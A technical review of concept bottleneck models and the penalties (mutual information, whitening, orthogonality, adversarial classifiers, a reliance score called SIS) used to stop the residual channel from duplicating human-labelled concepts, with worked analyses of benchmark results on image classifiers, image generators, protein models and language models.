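The mutual-information penalty worked best on CIFAR-100. Task accuracy stayed at 60%, and accuracy with correct superclasses rose from 72% to 83%. With random superclasses, accuracy fell from 59% to 8%, so the predicted class now depended on the superclass. With a random residual, the model scored 11%, the same as the plain bottleneck using its own predicted superclasses. This is the expected result without leakage, because randomizing the residual removes the information that the superclasses lack.

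The residual probably still held a little superclass information. If it held only the position within the superclass, and that position was right for 83% of the photographs, accuracy with random superclasses would be about 4% instead of 8%, because a random superclass is right only one time in twenty.

The linear methods barely helped on CIFAR-100. Whitening even lowered accuracy with correct superclasses from 72% to 68%, perhaps because it also removes the negative correlations among the 20 concept values. These correlations arise because only one superclass applies to each photograph.

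Whitening did much better on the knee dataset. It reduced accuracy with random concepts to 38%, about the level of the plain bottleneck, and lowered task accuracy by only one point. The mutual-information penalty reduced accuracy with random concepts to 40% and lowered task accuracy by five points. By this test alone, whitening would be the better choice.

With random residuals, the whitened model's accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, while the mutual-information model's fell only from 67% to 66%. The ten findings nearly determine the grade, so a model that used them properly would hardly need its residual. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the whitened model still depends on its residual, which they say explains why it gained less from correct concepts, reaching 90% instead of 94%.

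### Why accuracy fell with complete concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues predicted that decorrelation would lower accuracy when the concept set is too poor to be useful. But the mutual-information penalty also lowered task accuracy on two datasets with complete concepts, from 79% to 76% on the bird dataset with voted concepts and from 72% to 67% on the knee dataset. They describe the methods as performing about equally well on these datasets, and suggest that without interventions a model can draw on any mix of concepts and residual.

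They also conclude that the best decorrelation methods matched the baseline on complete concept sets. On the knee data, this holds only if the best method is chosen separately for each measure. The cross-covariance penalty kept the plain residual model's 72% task accuracy but reached only 82% when given the correct concepts. The mutual-information penalty reached 94% when given the correct concepts but had lower task accuracy than the plain bottleneck.

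The plain bottleneck helps explain the losses in accuracy, because a penalised model can always fall back on a constant residual, which makes it equivalent to a plain bottleneck. If training works well and the concept predictors are equally good, enforcing independence should therefore lower accuracy by no more than the residual had raised it.

| Task | Points the plain residual added to the bottleneck | Points lost to the mutual-information penalty |
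|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49 | 0 |
| Raw birds | 29 | 3 |
| Voted birds | 4 | 3 |
| Knees | 3 | 5 |

Given the correct concepts, the plain bottleneck gets nearly every label right on the bird data with voted concepts and on the knee data, so a residual can add almost nothing. With predicted concepts, the bottleneck scores only 75% on the birds and 69% on the knees. The residual's three or four extra points therefore came mostly from a second estimate of the concepts, like the copies in the bone-spur example, and penalizing dependence between the concepts and the residual removes that estimate.

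As in that example, the penalty instead raised accuracy with correct concepts, by three points on the voted birds and 16 points on the knees.

Koh and colleagues found a similar effect in their bird results. Without any residual, joint training gained about four points over independent training, as much as the plain residual gained in the benchmark. In both cases, the gain came from letting the label loss shape what reaches the label predictor.

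Removing duplicates cannot explain the whole loss on the knee benchmark, where the penalised model scored two points below the plain bottleneck. Chance differences between training runs might account for the rest. The penalty may also have been strong enough to disturb the shared network and, through it, the concept predictions.

All of these differences are small compared with the accuracy lost to errors in concept prediction, so better concept prediction could improve accuracy far more than the choice between penalties. Replacing predicted concepts with correct ones raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy by 24 points on the voted bird data and by 27 points on the knee data.

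### When corrections repay the loss

Whether the penalty is worth its cost depends on how often users correct the concepts. Suppose a user corrects every concept on a randomly chosen share p of the knee X-rays and none on the others. Compared with the plain residual model, the mutual-information penalty then changes average accuracy by

−5(1 − p) + 16p

percentage points. The change is positive once p exceeds 5/21, or about 24%. On the voted birds, where the penalty loses three points without corrections and gains three with them, p has to exceed 50%. On CIFAR-100 any corrections at all make the penalty worthwhile, and on the raw birds none do.

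These thresholds are rough because they come from rounded averages. They also assume that a user who corrects an image corrects everything. The benchmark has no results for partial corrections, which Verghese and colleagues consider the usual case.

A designer who knows that the concepts are complete can use the plain bottleneck, which is simpler. On the knee data, it beats the mutual-information model by 69% to 67% without corrections and by 96% to 94% with them. On the bird data with voted concepts, it is one point worse without corrections and three points better with them. Zabounidis and colleagues note that, when concepts are complete, residual models at best perform comparably to the bottleneck under interventions. The penalty matters most when the concepts are incomplete, or when the designer does not know whether they are.

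### The raw bird attributes

Zabounidis and colleagues write that disentanglement "only hurts performance" on the raw bird dataset because it forces the label predictor to use incorrect concepts. Consistent with this, accuracy with the mutual-information penalty fell from 76% to 73% using predicted attributes and from 77% to 75% using annotated ones. They do not claim that disentanglement is harmless on other datasets.

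Whitening, by contrast, raised the two figures by one and two points. These gains are weak evidence against the statement, because accuracy with random attributes stayed at 74%, so whitening evidently did little to make the model depend on its concepts.

Their explanation is less convincing for the raw attributes, which they class as a useless concept set. They measure usefulness by the accuracy of a plain bottleneck relative to chance. That accuracy is 94 times chance with the raw attributes but only 11 times chance with the CIFAR-100 superclasses, which they class as useful.

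They also argue that residual models learn to ignore the raw attributes, citing the small effect of random attributes. In the plain residual model, random attributes lowered accuracy only from 76% to 74%. But random superclasses also had little effect on CIFAR-100, lowering accuracy from 60% to 59%. A model with an unrestricted residual can ignore useful concepts as easily as poor ones, so the small drop doesn't show that the attributes are useless.

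Noise is a better description of the problem. The two bird tasks come close to a controlled experiment on it, since they use the same photographs and species and differ only in the majority vote. In ordinary use, the mutual-information penalty lowered task accuracy by three points in both. With corrections from annotated attributes, however, noise turned the penalty's effect from a three-point gain into a two-point loss.

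Three points probably understate what full independence would cost on the raw birds. Suppose the annotators' errors depend on the species but on nothing else in the photograph. The attributes C then relate to the residual R only through the species Y:

P(C|R) = Σ_y P(C|Y=y) · P(Y=y|R).

Independence requires this sum to be the same for every residual. If no species' distribution of annotated attributes is a combination of the other species' distributions, that can happen only if P(Y|R) is also the same for every residual. An independent residual would then contain no information about the label, as with a single noisy concept, and accuracy would fall towards the plain bottleneck's 47%.

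With random attributes, the mutual-information model still identified 54% of the raw bird images, compared with 2% for the plain bottleneck, so its residual clearly held a great deal of information about the species. The measured loss of three points came from only a partial separation of concepts and residual. Complete separation could lower accuracy by up to 29 points if the concept predictor were no better than the bottleneck's. Real annotation errors also depend on pose and lighting, so the argument holds only approximately.

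The separation was also incomplete on the voted birds, with 19% accuracy under random attributes. But the plain bottleneck is only four points less accurate than the plain residual model there, so completing the separation should lower accuracy only a little further.

### Chance differences between runs

The paper plots standard deviations for the interventions, but its table of results has no error bars. It therefore doesn't report how much the task accuracies, which show the loss in accuracy from decorrelation, vary between runs.

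With three runs per model and a standard deviation of s points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.82s. In a t-test at the 5% level, a three-point loss would be significant only if s were below about 1.3, and the five-point loss on the knee benchmark only if s were below about 2.2. The size of the test set matters less. With 5,000 test images, for example, an accuracy of 76% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

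The linear methods give a rough estimate of s. Across the four tasks, eight comparisons pit a linear method against the plain residual model. Task accuracy is the same in six, one point higher with the linear method in one, and one point lower in the other. If the linear methods have no real effect on accuracy, this spread is due to chance alone and corresponds to an s of about 0.6.

By that standard, losses of three to five points are too large to be due to chance. The estimate is crude because the published figures are rounded. It also may not apply to the mutual-information models, because their training alternates between two networks, which could make the results vary more. Still, the losses on three of the four tasks are more likely real than not.

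### Residual size and penalty strength

The results table omits the residual size, though the discussion suggests that it is the largest one. The size matters because the plain residual model gets worse under interventions as its residual grows. On CIFAR-100, the plain residual and cross-covariance models' accuracy with correct superclasses peaked at a residual of about two numbers and then declined, while the mutual-information model kept improving with size.

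A small residual suits this task because one number can hold the position within the superclass, while a larger residual has room for the complete class. The penalty's eleven-point advantage with correct superclasses was therefore probably measured against a plain residual model of an unfavourable size. The advantage would be smaller against a plain residual of two numbers. Limiting the residual's size could also be a simple way for designers to protect against leakage, at least when they know roughly how much information the concepts lack.

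On the bird dataset with raw attribute labels, accuracy given the annotated attributes rose with residual size for every method, because predictions relied mostly on the residual. On the bird dataset with voted labels and on the knee dataset, a larger residual lowered accuracy given correct concepts for the plain and cross-covariance models, while whitening and the mutual-information penalty kept it nearly steady.

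A bigger gap is that the benchmark's main text gives neither the weights of the two penalties nor the results of varying them. It mentions two updates as a possible setting for whitening but does not state how many the image models used. So each method appears at only one setting, though other settings could give a different trade-off between accuracy and leakage. A mutual-information penalty with a lower weight might have lowered accuracy less but also removed less leakage. A stronger cross-covariance penalty might have removed more leakage, especially with a formula that centres the activations and includes every pair of concept and residual unit.

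The interventions give some indication of where the chosen weight was too high or too low. On the knee data, the mutual-information model's residual had almost no influence left, and accuracy had fallen below that of the plain bottleneck. A lower weight might recover some of the five lost points without bringing back much leakage. On the two bird tasks, much of the leakage remained, so a higher weight might separate the channels further, though it would probably reduce accuracy further on the raw birds.

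Such a pattern would resemble Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, in which most of the benefit came at a moderate weight and most of the accuracy loss at a high one. Confirming it would require testing a series of weights on each task. Using a single setting also makes the ranking of the methods uncertain. On the knee X-rays, whitening had four points higher task accuracy than the mutual-information penalty, but four points lower accuracy when both were given correct concepts. If users corrected all the concepts on fewer than half of the X-rays, the whitened model would have the higher average accuracy.

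### The 2026 claim of no loss

In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues claimed that a mutual-information penalty reduces the overlap between concepts and residual "without sacrificing predictive performance".

Three of the 2026 paper's five datasets also appear in the 2023 benchmark, where the penalty did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by three points on each version of the birds dataset and five on the knee dataset. All six researchers behind the benchmark also worked on the 2026 paper, along with Woojun Kim. The 2026 claim is therefore the group's revised assessment of its own approach, not an independent confirmation.

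Whether the 2023 figures support the claim depends on which model the penalised one is supposed to match. If it is the plain bottleneck, they come close. The mutual-information model beat the bottleneck by 49 points on CIFAR-100, by 26 on the raw bird data and by one on the voted bird data, and fell short only on the knee data, by two points. If it is the plain residual model, the 2023 figures contradict the claim on three of the four tasks, and the claim could hold only if something about the models or their training had changed.

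Two changes could remove the accuracy loss. A lower penalty weight might be enough on the knee data. Better concept predictors should help on both complete concept sets, since a second estimate of the concepts adds little when the first is already accurate. Neither change would help much with noisy annotations like those in the raw bird data.

It is therefore plausible that decorrelation doesn't reduce accuracy when the concepts are clean, whether or not they are complete, but doubtful when they are noisy. The linear methods also preserved accuracy on CIFAR-100 while leaving most of the leakage in place, so unchanged accuracy is evidence for a penalty only if the same models also respond strongly to random concepts.

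### Evidence from other groups

Two studies by other groups use some of the same data but address different questions. Galliamov and colleagues tested their penalty on the concept scores of six families of concept bottleneck models. None of these models had a residual, so the results neither support nor contradict the losses in the 2023 benchmark.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* studies residuals, which have 20 units in most experiments. It compares its model with two bottlenecks that use binary concepts, a model that represents each concept as a vector, and an unrestricted network. None of these models penalizes dependence between concepts and residual, so the comparison can't show how much such a penalty reduces accuracy.

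Its datasets, however, would allow a better test than the ones Zabounidis and colleagues used in 2023. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs, and the study trains one set of models on 112 attributes and another on 22 of them. It also reduces the attributes from 85 to nine for a dataset of 37,322 animal photographs in 50 classes. The labels and photographs stay the same, and the remaining attributes are no noisier.

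CIFAR-100 is the only task in the 2023 benchmark with clean but incomplete concepts, and it is unusually easy because its superclasses are all the same size. Bird attributes overlap and correlate far less regularly. Zabounidis and colleagues call for tests on a broader range of useful but incomplete concept sets.

Removing attributes from the bird dataset with voted attributes would show how much the mutual-information penalty reduces accuracy when concepts are missing, and adding annotation errors to the full attribute set would show the effect when they are noisy. With accurate annotations, a penalised model should stay close in accuracy to the plain residual model as attributes are removed, provided the network can encode the missing information independently of the remaining concepts. With noisy annotations, the accuracy gap should widen as the penalty's weight increases.

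The same experiment could also replace the all-or-nothing corrections of the 2023 benchmark. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* corrects a growing share of randomly chosen concepts and records the accuracy at each step. Applying this procedure to penalised residual models would show how many concepts a user has to correct before the separation makes up for the accuracy it lost.

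## Separating concepts from the rest in generative and language models

Unlike a classifier with a complete concept set, a model that generates images, proteins or text needs a residual, because no practical list of concepts determines its output. In Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity portraits, each face has 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling", which together supply at most 40 bits. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits, and even if compression removed 99% of them, nearly 1,000 would remain. The residual has to supply the rest, including the background, the pose and the exact shape of the face.

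Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built models for text classification and generation. Their classifiers sorted reviews, news and encyclopedia entries using 208 to 476 concepts and no residual. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of a fine-tuned black-box model on all four datasets, partly because they set a concept's target score to zero whenever the concept and the text belonged to different categories, so the targets already encoded the label. For generation, they judged that concepts alone were not enough and added an unlabelled layer.

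### Orthogonal embeddings in image generators

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, inserted a concept layer into three kinds of image generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders and diffusion models. Each concept i has two vectors, wᵢ⁺ for "present" and wᵢ⁻ for "absent". The model mixes them according to the predicted probability pᵢ that the concept is present:

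wᵢ = pᵢwᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)wᵢ⁻.

A user turns on "smiling" by setting its probability to 1. Another vector, u, has no annotation and serves as the residual. The rest of the generator receives all the vectors.

To discourage u from duplicating the known concepts, Ismail and colleagues add an orthogonality loss to the generator's usual loss and the concept loss. For one image with k concepts, it is

L_orth = (1/k) Σᵢ |cos(wᵢ, u)|,

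where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Whereas Sheth and Kahou's orthogonal loss separates the concepts from one another, this one separates them only from the residual. It needs no annotations, so unannotated images can contribute to it. In one experiment, annotating about 20% of the images gave as much control over the concepts as annotating all of them.

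The loss constrains the angle between vectors within each image, but not their statistical dependence across images. Suppose the vector for "smiling" is (1, 0) in smiling faces and (−1, 0) in others, while u is (0, 1) in smiling faces and (0, −1) in others. The two vectors are perpendicular in every image, so the loss is zero, but u is enough to tell whether a face is smiling. Even the cross-covariance penalty would be nonzero here, because the first number in the "smiling" vector always equals the second number in u.

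The loss can also penalise independent vectors. Suppose the concept vector is (1, a) and the residual is (1, b), where a and b are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The cosine is then 1 for half of the images and 0 for the others, so the loss averages 0.5 even though the vectors share no information. In higher dimensions, a low loss is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.20 in 16 dimensions and 0.05 in 256.

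The loss nevertheless improved control in the experiments. Ismail and colleagues selected generated images in which a classifier did not detect a given concept, turned the concept on, and generated the images again. Steerability is the share of new images in which the classifier detected the concept. They removed one component of the GAN at a time:

| Model | Average steerability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6% |
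| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| Without the unknown vector u | 16.5% |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0% |

The orthogonality loss thus added 5.7 percentage points. The ablation has no error bars, but the full model's average varied by about half a point over three repeats, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Control remained poor for some concepts. Turning on "male" worked in 54% of images, but turning on "mouth open" worked in only 8%. Two conventional GANs that received the concepts as inputs did worse on average, at about 9%.

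Ismail and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Adding the whole concept layer barely changed the FID, from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN, 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model, and 8.4 to 8.2 for an autoencoder. They do not report the FID with only the orthogonality loss removed, so the effect of that loss on image quality is unknown.

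Removing u raised the FID to 44.1, which confirms that the generator needs a residual. It also reduced steerability, even though nothing could then bypass the concepts. The classifier may have had trouble recognising concepts in such poor images.

### The same loss in a protein model

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, applied decorrelation to models that fill in missing amino acids in a protein sequence. The models use 718 concepts, such as electric charge and aromaticity (the share of three particular amino acids in the sequence). This share doesn't reveal where those amino acids occur, so the models also need an unlabelled vector for each position. The decorrelation loss is the average absolute cosine between these vectors and the concept embedding.

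Here, the model represents a concept by multiplying a learned vector by the concept's value, which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by a positive number changes the vector's length but not its direction, so with a single concept, the residual could record whether the value was 0.1 or 0.9 without affecting the loss, as long as it stayed perpendicular to the concept's vector. With hundreds of concepts, the direction of the combined embedding depends on their relative values, so the loss becomes more informative, but it still constrains only angles.

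The study measured prediction quality by perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely amino acids. With 150 million parameters, the concept model had a perplexity of 3.20, compared with 2.97 and 4.84 for two ordinary protein models. With 3 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 2.50, compared with 3.01 for an ordinary model. The design is competitive, but these models differ in more than the concept layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separation worsens predictions.

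When Ismail and colleagues tried to raise or lower one of 14 measurable properties, the concept model almost always moved it in the right direction. It did so over 15 percentage points more often than models that received the concepts as extra inputs. Those models lacked both the orthogonality loss and the concept layer, so the difference can't be attributed to the loss alone. Larger concept models predicted amino acids better but were no easier to control. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't guarantee disentanglement and that concept information can remain in the unlabelled vectors.

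### Training the residual against a classifier

The text generator of Sun and colleagues starts from Llama 3, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters. Its internal representation feeds two parallel layers, one with a unit per concept and one without labels. A single linear layer combines them to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Sun and colleagues worried that this last layer would rely on the unlabelled units and ignore the concepts, so they added a linear classifier that tries to identify the concept from the unlabelled units alone. Training makes two opposed updates:

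1. The classifier learns to identify the concept, by minimising the cross-entropy between its prediction and the annotation.
2. The unlabelled layer learns to leave the classifier undecided, by minimising Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept j.

The second loss is the negative entropy of the classifier's prediction. With four news categories, it is −0.17 when the classifier gives one category 97% and the others 1% each, and it reaches its minimum of −1.39 when all four get 25%. The first loss updates only the classifier, and the second updates only the part of the model that produces the residual. If the second loss also updated the classifier, the classifier could lower it by predicting equal probabilities, without any change in the residual. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

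Training the residual so that the classifier gives each category equal probability is safer than training it so that the classifier is wrong. If the classifier were wrong every time about a yes-or-no concept, the residual would still contain the concept, since reversing each answer would recover it. But equal probability is the right target only when the categories are equally common. If 10% of texts contain a concept, the best prediction from an independent residual is 10%, not 50%, so one update would keep moving the prediction toward 10% and the other toward 50%.

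A linear classifier can detect only linear dependence on the concepts, so the residual may still depend on them non-linearly, as it can after whitening. A classifier with more layers could detect non-linear dependence too, but the two opposing updates would be harder to balance.

Sun and colleagues tested control over the generated text by setting one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generating 100 tokens without a prompt, and using a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. The table compares models trained with and without adversarial training. "Concept accuracy" is how often the most active concept unit matches the text's annotation.

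| Dataset | Concept accuracy, without → with | Steerability, without → with | Perplexity, without → with | Perplexity of fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 96.8% → 96.4% | 57% → 82% | 59.2 → 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.3% → 98.6% | 69% → 95% | 12.4 → 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News (AG News) | 94.2% → 94.4% | 52% → 85% | 17.9 → 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.3% → 99.2% | 21% → 76% | 35.1 → 37.6 | 41.5 |

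Adversarial training raised steerability by 25 to 55 percentage points and hardly affected concept accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without it as close to random generation. That fits the film reviews, where chance is 50%, but steerability was about twice chance for the news (52%) and about three times chance for the encyclopedia entries (21%, with 14 categories). The concept units evidently had some influence even when the residual could duplicate them.

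Perplexity increased by 2% to 7% on three datasets and almost doubled on the film reviews. Sun and colleagues consider small differences unimportant because perplexity can rise to around 500 when text loses its fluency. This argument is more convincing for the first three datasets than for the film reviews. On Yelp and AG News, the concept model was considerably worse than fine-tuned Llama 3, but most of that gap was there without adversarial training, so adding a concept layer hurt performance more than separating it from the residual did.

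Sun and colleagues computed these perplexities by scoring the generated sentences with the original Llama 3, rather than by the usual test of how well each model predicts real text. Bland or repetitive sentences can score well by this measure, and the film-review model without adversarial training scored better than the ordinary fine-tuned model. The perplexities show whether the text stayed reasonably fluent, but not precisely how much predictive ability the model lost.

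### Concept modules at larger scale

Training a generator from scratch with a concept layer is expensive. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes cheaper methods for image generators that avoid training from scratch. Guide Labs instead trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, with concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text for this purpose.

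Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* divides the model's representation into about 33,000 annotated concepts, about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without annotations, and a residual for whatever remains. The learned concepts reduce how much the residual has to represent, but this division alone doesn't stop a learned concept from duplicating an annotated one.

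Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module shifted the scaling curve slightly, with a penalty that did not grow as computing power increased. They also report that annotated and unannotated representations separated more cleanly with more computing power, whereas larger protein models gave no better control. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That difference in training makes it hard to attribute the gap to the concepts. Both comparisons measure the effect of the whole concept module, so neither isolates how preventing overlap affects performance.

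According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to token predictions on held-out text, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes both annotated and learned concepts. The learned ones have no annotations during training, so they resemble the residual of an ordinary concept bottleneck model more than its concepts. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the prediction passes through concepts that people chose. It also doesn't measure leakage, only reliance on the residual.

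### Comparison with the image classifiers

The two ablations, which changed only the separation method, add most clearly to the classification evidence. In both, separation gave users more control, as the mutual-information penalty did for the CIFAR-100 superclasses. In most of the text experiments, quality also fell only slightly. This fits the theory, because the concepts were mostly clean but extremely incomplete. A news category gives at most two bits about an article, and an independent residual can supply the rest. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about noisy or complete concept sets.

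The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because task accuracy counts correct labels and a generated image or text has no single correct version. FID and perplexity measure how realistic the output looks, so a change in either cannot be converted into points of accuracy. Sun and colleagues' concept accuracy cannot be used instead, since it measures how well the model recognises concepts, not how well it predicts tokens from them.

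Steerability most resembles accuracy under random concepts, because both measure whether the output follows a concept the user imposed. The image test preserves much of the conflict between the imposed concept and the residual, since the user turns on a concept that the original image lacked. The text test is milder because, without a prompt, the residual initially carries no contrary topic, and once the model has written a few words on the chosen topic, those words support the user's choice.

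This difference may help explain why a linear classifier was enough to greatly improve control over text, while whitening and the cross-covariance penalty barely changed how CIFAR-100 models responded to random superclasses. A stricter test would be to give the language model a prompt about sport, set the concept to business, and compare the results with and without adversarial training.

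## Penalising reliance on the residual instead of dependence

A residual that shares no information with the concepts can still supply most of what a model uses to predict the label. Debot and Marra therefore object to using disentanglement, which is their term for making the residual independent of the concepts, to make predictions interpretable. They propose penalising the model's reliance on the residual instead.

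Suppose the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 formed two equal groups instead of 20 superclasses, and the group were the only concept. The concept would supply 1 of the 6.64 bits that identify a class. A residual encoding the position within the group, from 1 to 50, would supply the other 5.64 bits, or 85%. Leakage would be zero, but the concept could not explain why the model predicted "otter" rather than one of the other 49 classes in the same group. If the concept were independent of the label, the residual could encode the class and determine every prediction, again without leakage.

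Debot and Marra call a prediction representation-interpretable if it comes only from units with a human meaning, which in these models are the concepts. They call a model functionally interpretable if its label predictor is a simple function, such as a linear layer or a set of logic rules. A linear layer that puts all its weight on one residual unit is functionally interpretable, but its predictions don't use the concepts. A label predictor that ignores the residual gives representation-interpretable predictions whatever the residual contains, so this kind of interpretability doesn't require the residual to be independent of the concepts.

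The 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues supports the objection. On CIFAR-100, the mutual-information model had by far the best separation, but a random residual lowered its accuracy from 60% to 11%. At least 49% of its predictions must therefore have changed.

### Bottleneck mode and the Sidechannel Independence Score

To measure reliance, Debot and Marra run a model in two modes. With concepts c and residual r, the modes are

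default: p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(r|x) p(y|c,r)
bottleneck: p̄(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(r) p(y|c,r),

where the sums run over all values of c and r. In bottleneck mode, the residual no longer depends on the image, so only the concepts can make the prediction differ from one image to another. In principle, p(r) is the distribution of residuals over the training set. Averaging predictions over every training residual would be slow, so for models whose residual is a vector, they use the average residual.

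The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same label. A score of 100% means removing the residual changes no prediction. The test resembles a random residual intervention, but it counts unchanged predictions instead of correct ones, so the score can be computed without labels.

The table applies it to three idealised models with the original CIFAR-100 superclasses.

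| Residual | What the label predictor uses | Leakage (bits) | SIS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position within the superclass | Superclass and position | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Complete class | Residual only | 4.32 | 1% | 100% |
| Complete class | Superclass only | 4.32 | 100% | 20% |

The model with no leakage has a low SIS, and the model with a perfect SIS has a residual full of concept information.

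The score also limits accuracy. A default prediction can be correct only if the bottleneck prediction is correct too or the two differ, so

accuracy ≤ bottleneck accuracy + (1 − SIS).

Superclasses alone allow at most 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a model with an SIS of 90% can't exceed 30%. Low reliance on the residual therefore greatly reduces accuracy when concepts are missing, whereas an independent residual can keep full accuracy. When the concepts are complete and the label predictor can combine them, low reliance only has to give up the accuracy that the residual adds by compensating for errors in concept prediction.

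An SIS is hard to interpret unless we know how common each label is. If a model labels 80% of faces "young" in default mode and all of them "young" in bottleneck mode, the SIS is 80% even though the concepts contribute nothing. The average residual can also be unlike any real one. The residual that places the classes around a circle has its average at the centre, where no image lies. A label predictor with several layers may behave unpredictably there.

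Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of a score measured on n test inputs:

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

They give the example of a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043, so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of two points, the right-hand side is 0.90, which guarantees only 10% confidence. A 95% interval that narrow would need about 4,600 inputs.

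### The penalty

The SIS changes only when a predicted label flips, so it provides no useful gradient. Debot and Marra therefore penalise the difference between the two modes' probabilities. Written as a loss, their objective is

L = label loss + α · concept loss + β · D(p, p̄),

where D is a divergence between the default and bottleneck predictions, such as the total variation distance. For each training image, the model computes the label once with the image's residual and once with a replacement. The replacement is a single vector that the model learns during training, which is cheaper than averaging over the training set and can make bottleneck mode more accurate. Unlike CLUB, the method needs no auxiliary network to estimate a distribution. With β = 0, the residual is unrestricted, and with a very large β, the model behaves like a plain bottleneck.

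The penalty does not target duplicated concept information, so it can leave some duplication in place. In the knee X-ray example, suppose there is one concept, "bone spur", and the residual contains three copies of it. Presence is coded as 1 and absence as −1, a linear label predictor gives all four inputs the same weight w, and the replacement residual is zero. If the concept and the copies agree on a training image with a spur, the label score is 4w in default mode and w in bottleneck mode. At w = 1, the label probabilities are 98% and 73%. At w = 5, both exceed 99%, so the penalty has almost disappeared, but the copies still have three times the concept's weight between them and override it when they disagree with it.

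With the earlier test accuracies of 80% for the concept and 90% for the copies, the modes agree on 90% of images if the copies are wrong only where the concept is also wrong. This agreement suggests low reliance, but the copies still override a user's corrections. A random concept intervention would reveal the problem. The loophole is smaller if the concept predictor also makes mistakes on training images, because the copies and the concept then disagree and the penalty rises sharply. Debot and Marra train the label predictor on predicted concepts, so their models are trained on such images.

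### Experiments on faces and digits

Debot and Marra tested the penalty on two datasets. In CelebA, a dataset of portraits, models predicted three labels (male, young and attractive) using the remaining attributes as concepts, which do not fully determine the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two images of handwritten digits, the concepts state which digits they are, and the label is their sum. These concepts fully determine the label, but the label predictor has to add the digits.

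The models differed mainly in their label predictors, which included neural networks, linear layers and logic rules. For each model, the researchers tried a range of penalty weights up to 5 and plotted the runs with the best combinations of accuracy and SIS. The curves therefore show what a designer could achieve by careful tuning, and a typical weight may do worse.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition with neural label predictors, which could have computed every sum from the concepts. With the penalty, those models reached high accuracy without relying on the residual. The penalty also made models respond more to corrected concepts.

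On CelebA, the most accurate linear residual model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The researchers chose the most accurate setting on validation data in each case, so the 0.19-point loss is close to the smallest possible, and a higher SIS may lower accuracy further. The penalty also changed how this model predicted "young". Many of the largest weights belonged to residual units without the penalty, whereas with it they belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Weights alone are weak evidence of reliance, though, because a residual unit with larger values can have the same effect with a smaller weight.

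On MNIST-Addition, linear label predictors were either accurate but wholly dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra attribute this to the predictors' limited expressive power. One of the rule-based models, the Concept Memory Reasoner, also failed, although several rules together can represent addition. When they gave it rules from a decision tree, it achieved near-perfect accuracy and SIS, so its original difficulty was in learning the rules.

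The linear models fail because their label predictor has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. The output for "the sum is 1" has to be positive for the digits 0 and 1 in either order, and negative for two zeros and for two ones. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which no linear function can reproduce. A linear layer would suffice if the model instead chose the sum with the highest score. It could give each candidate sum s the score 2s(d₁ + d₂) − s², where d₁ and d₂ are the digits. For 3 and 4, the scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48, so the model picks 7. The collapse therefore comes from the separate linear outputs and does not show that adding digits generally requires a residual.

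### The claim that disentanglement harms accuracy

Debot and Marra also claim that enforcing disentanglement "substantially harms accuracy" in models that use the residual to make up for a simple label predictor. They support this with an argument in an appendix. None of their experiments trains a model with a penalty on dependence between concepts and residual, and they give no figure to support "substantially".

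The argument concerns the Concept Memory Reasoner, whose residual selects one logic rule for each image. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, a residual independent of them contains nothing relevant and can't select the right rule. Selection becomes effectively random, so Debot and Marra conclude that accuracy would collapse.

The reasoning is sound, but the size of the loss depends on the rules. In the exclusive-or task, one rule predicts a positive label when only the first concept is present, and another when only the second is. A residual that selects the right rule gives 100% accuracy. Selecting a rule at random lowers accuracy to 75%, because each rule is right for three of the four concept combinations. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The loss could be larger on tasks that need more rules. The model could also avoid the loss by applying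 all its rules at once, as it already does in bottleneck mode.

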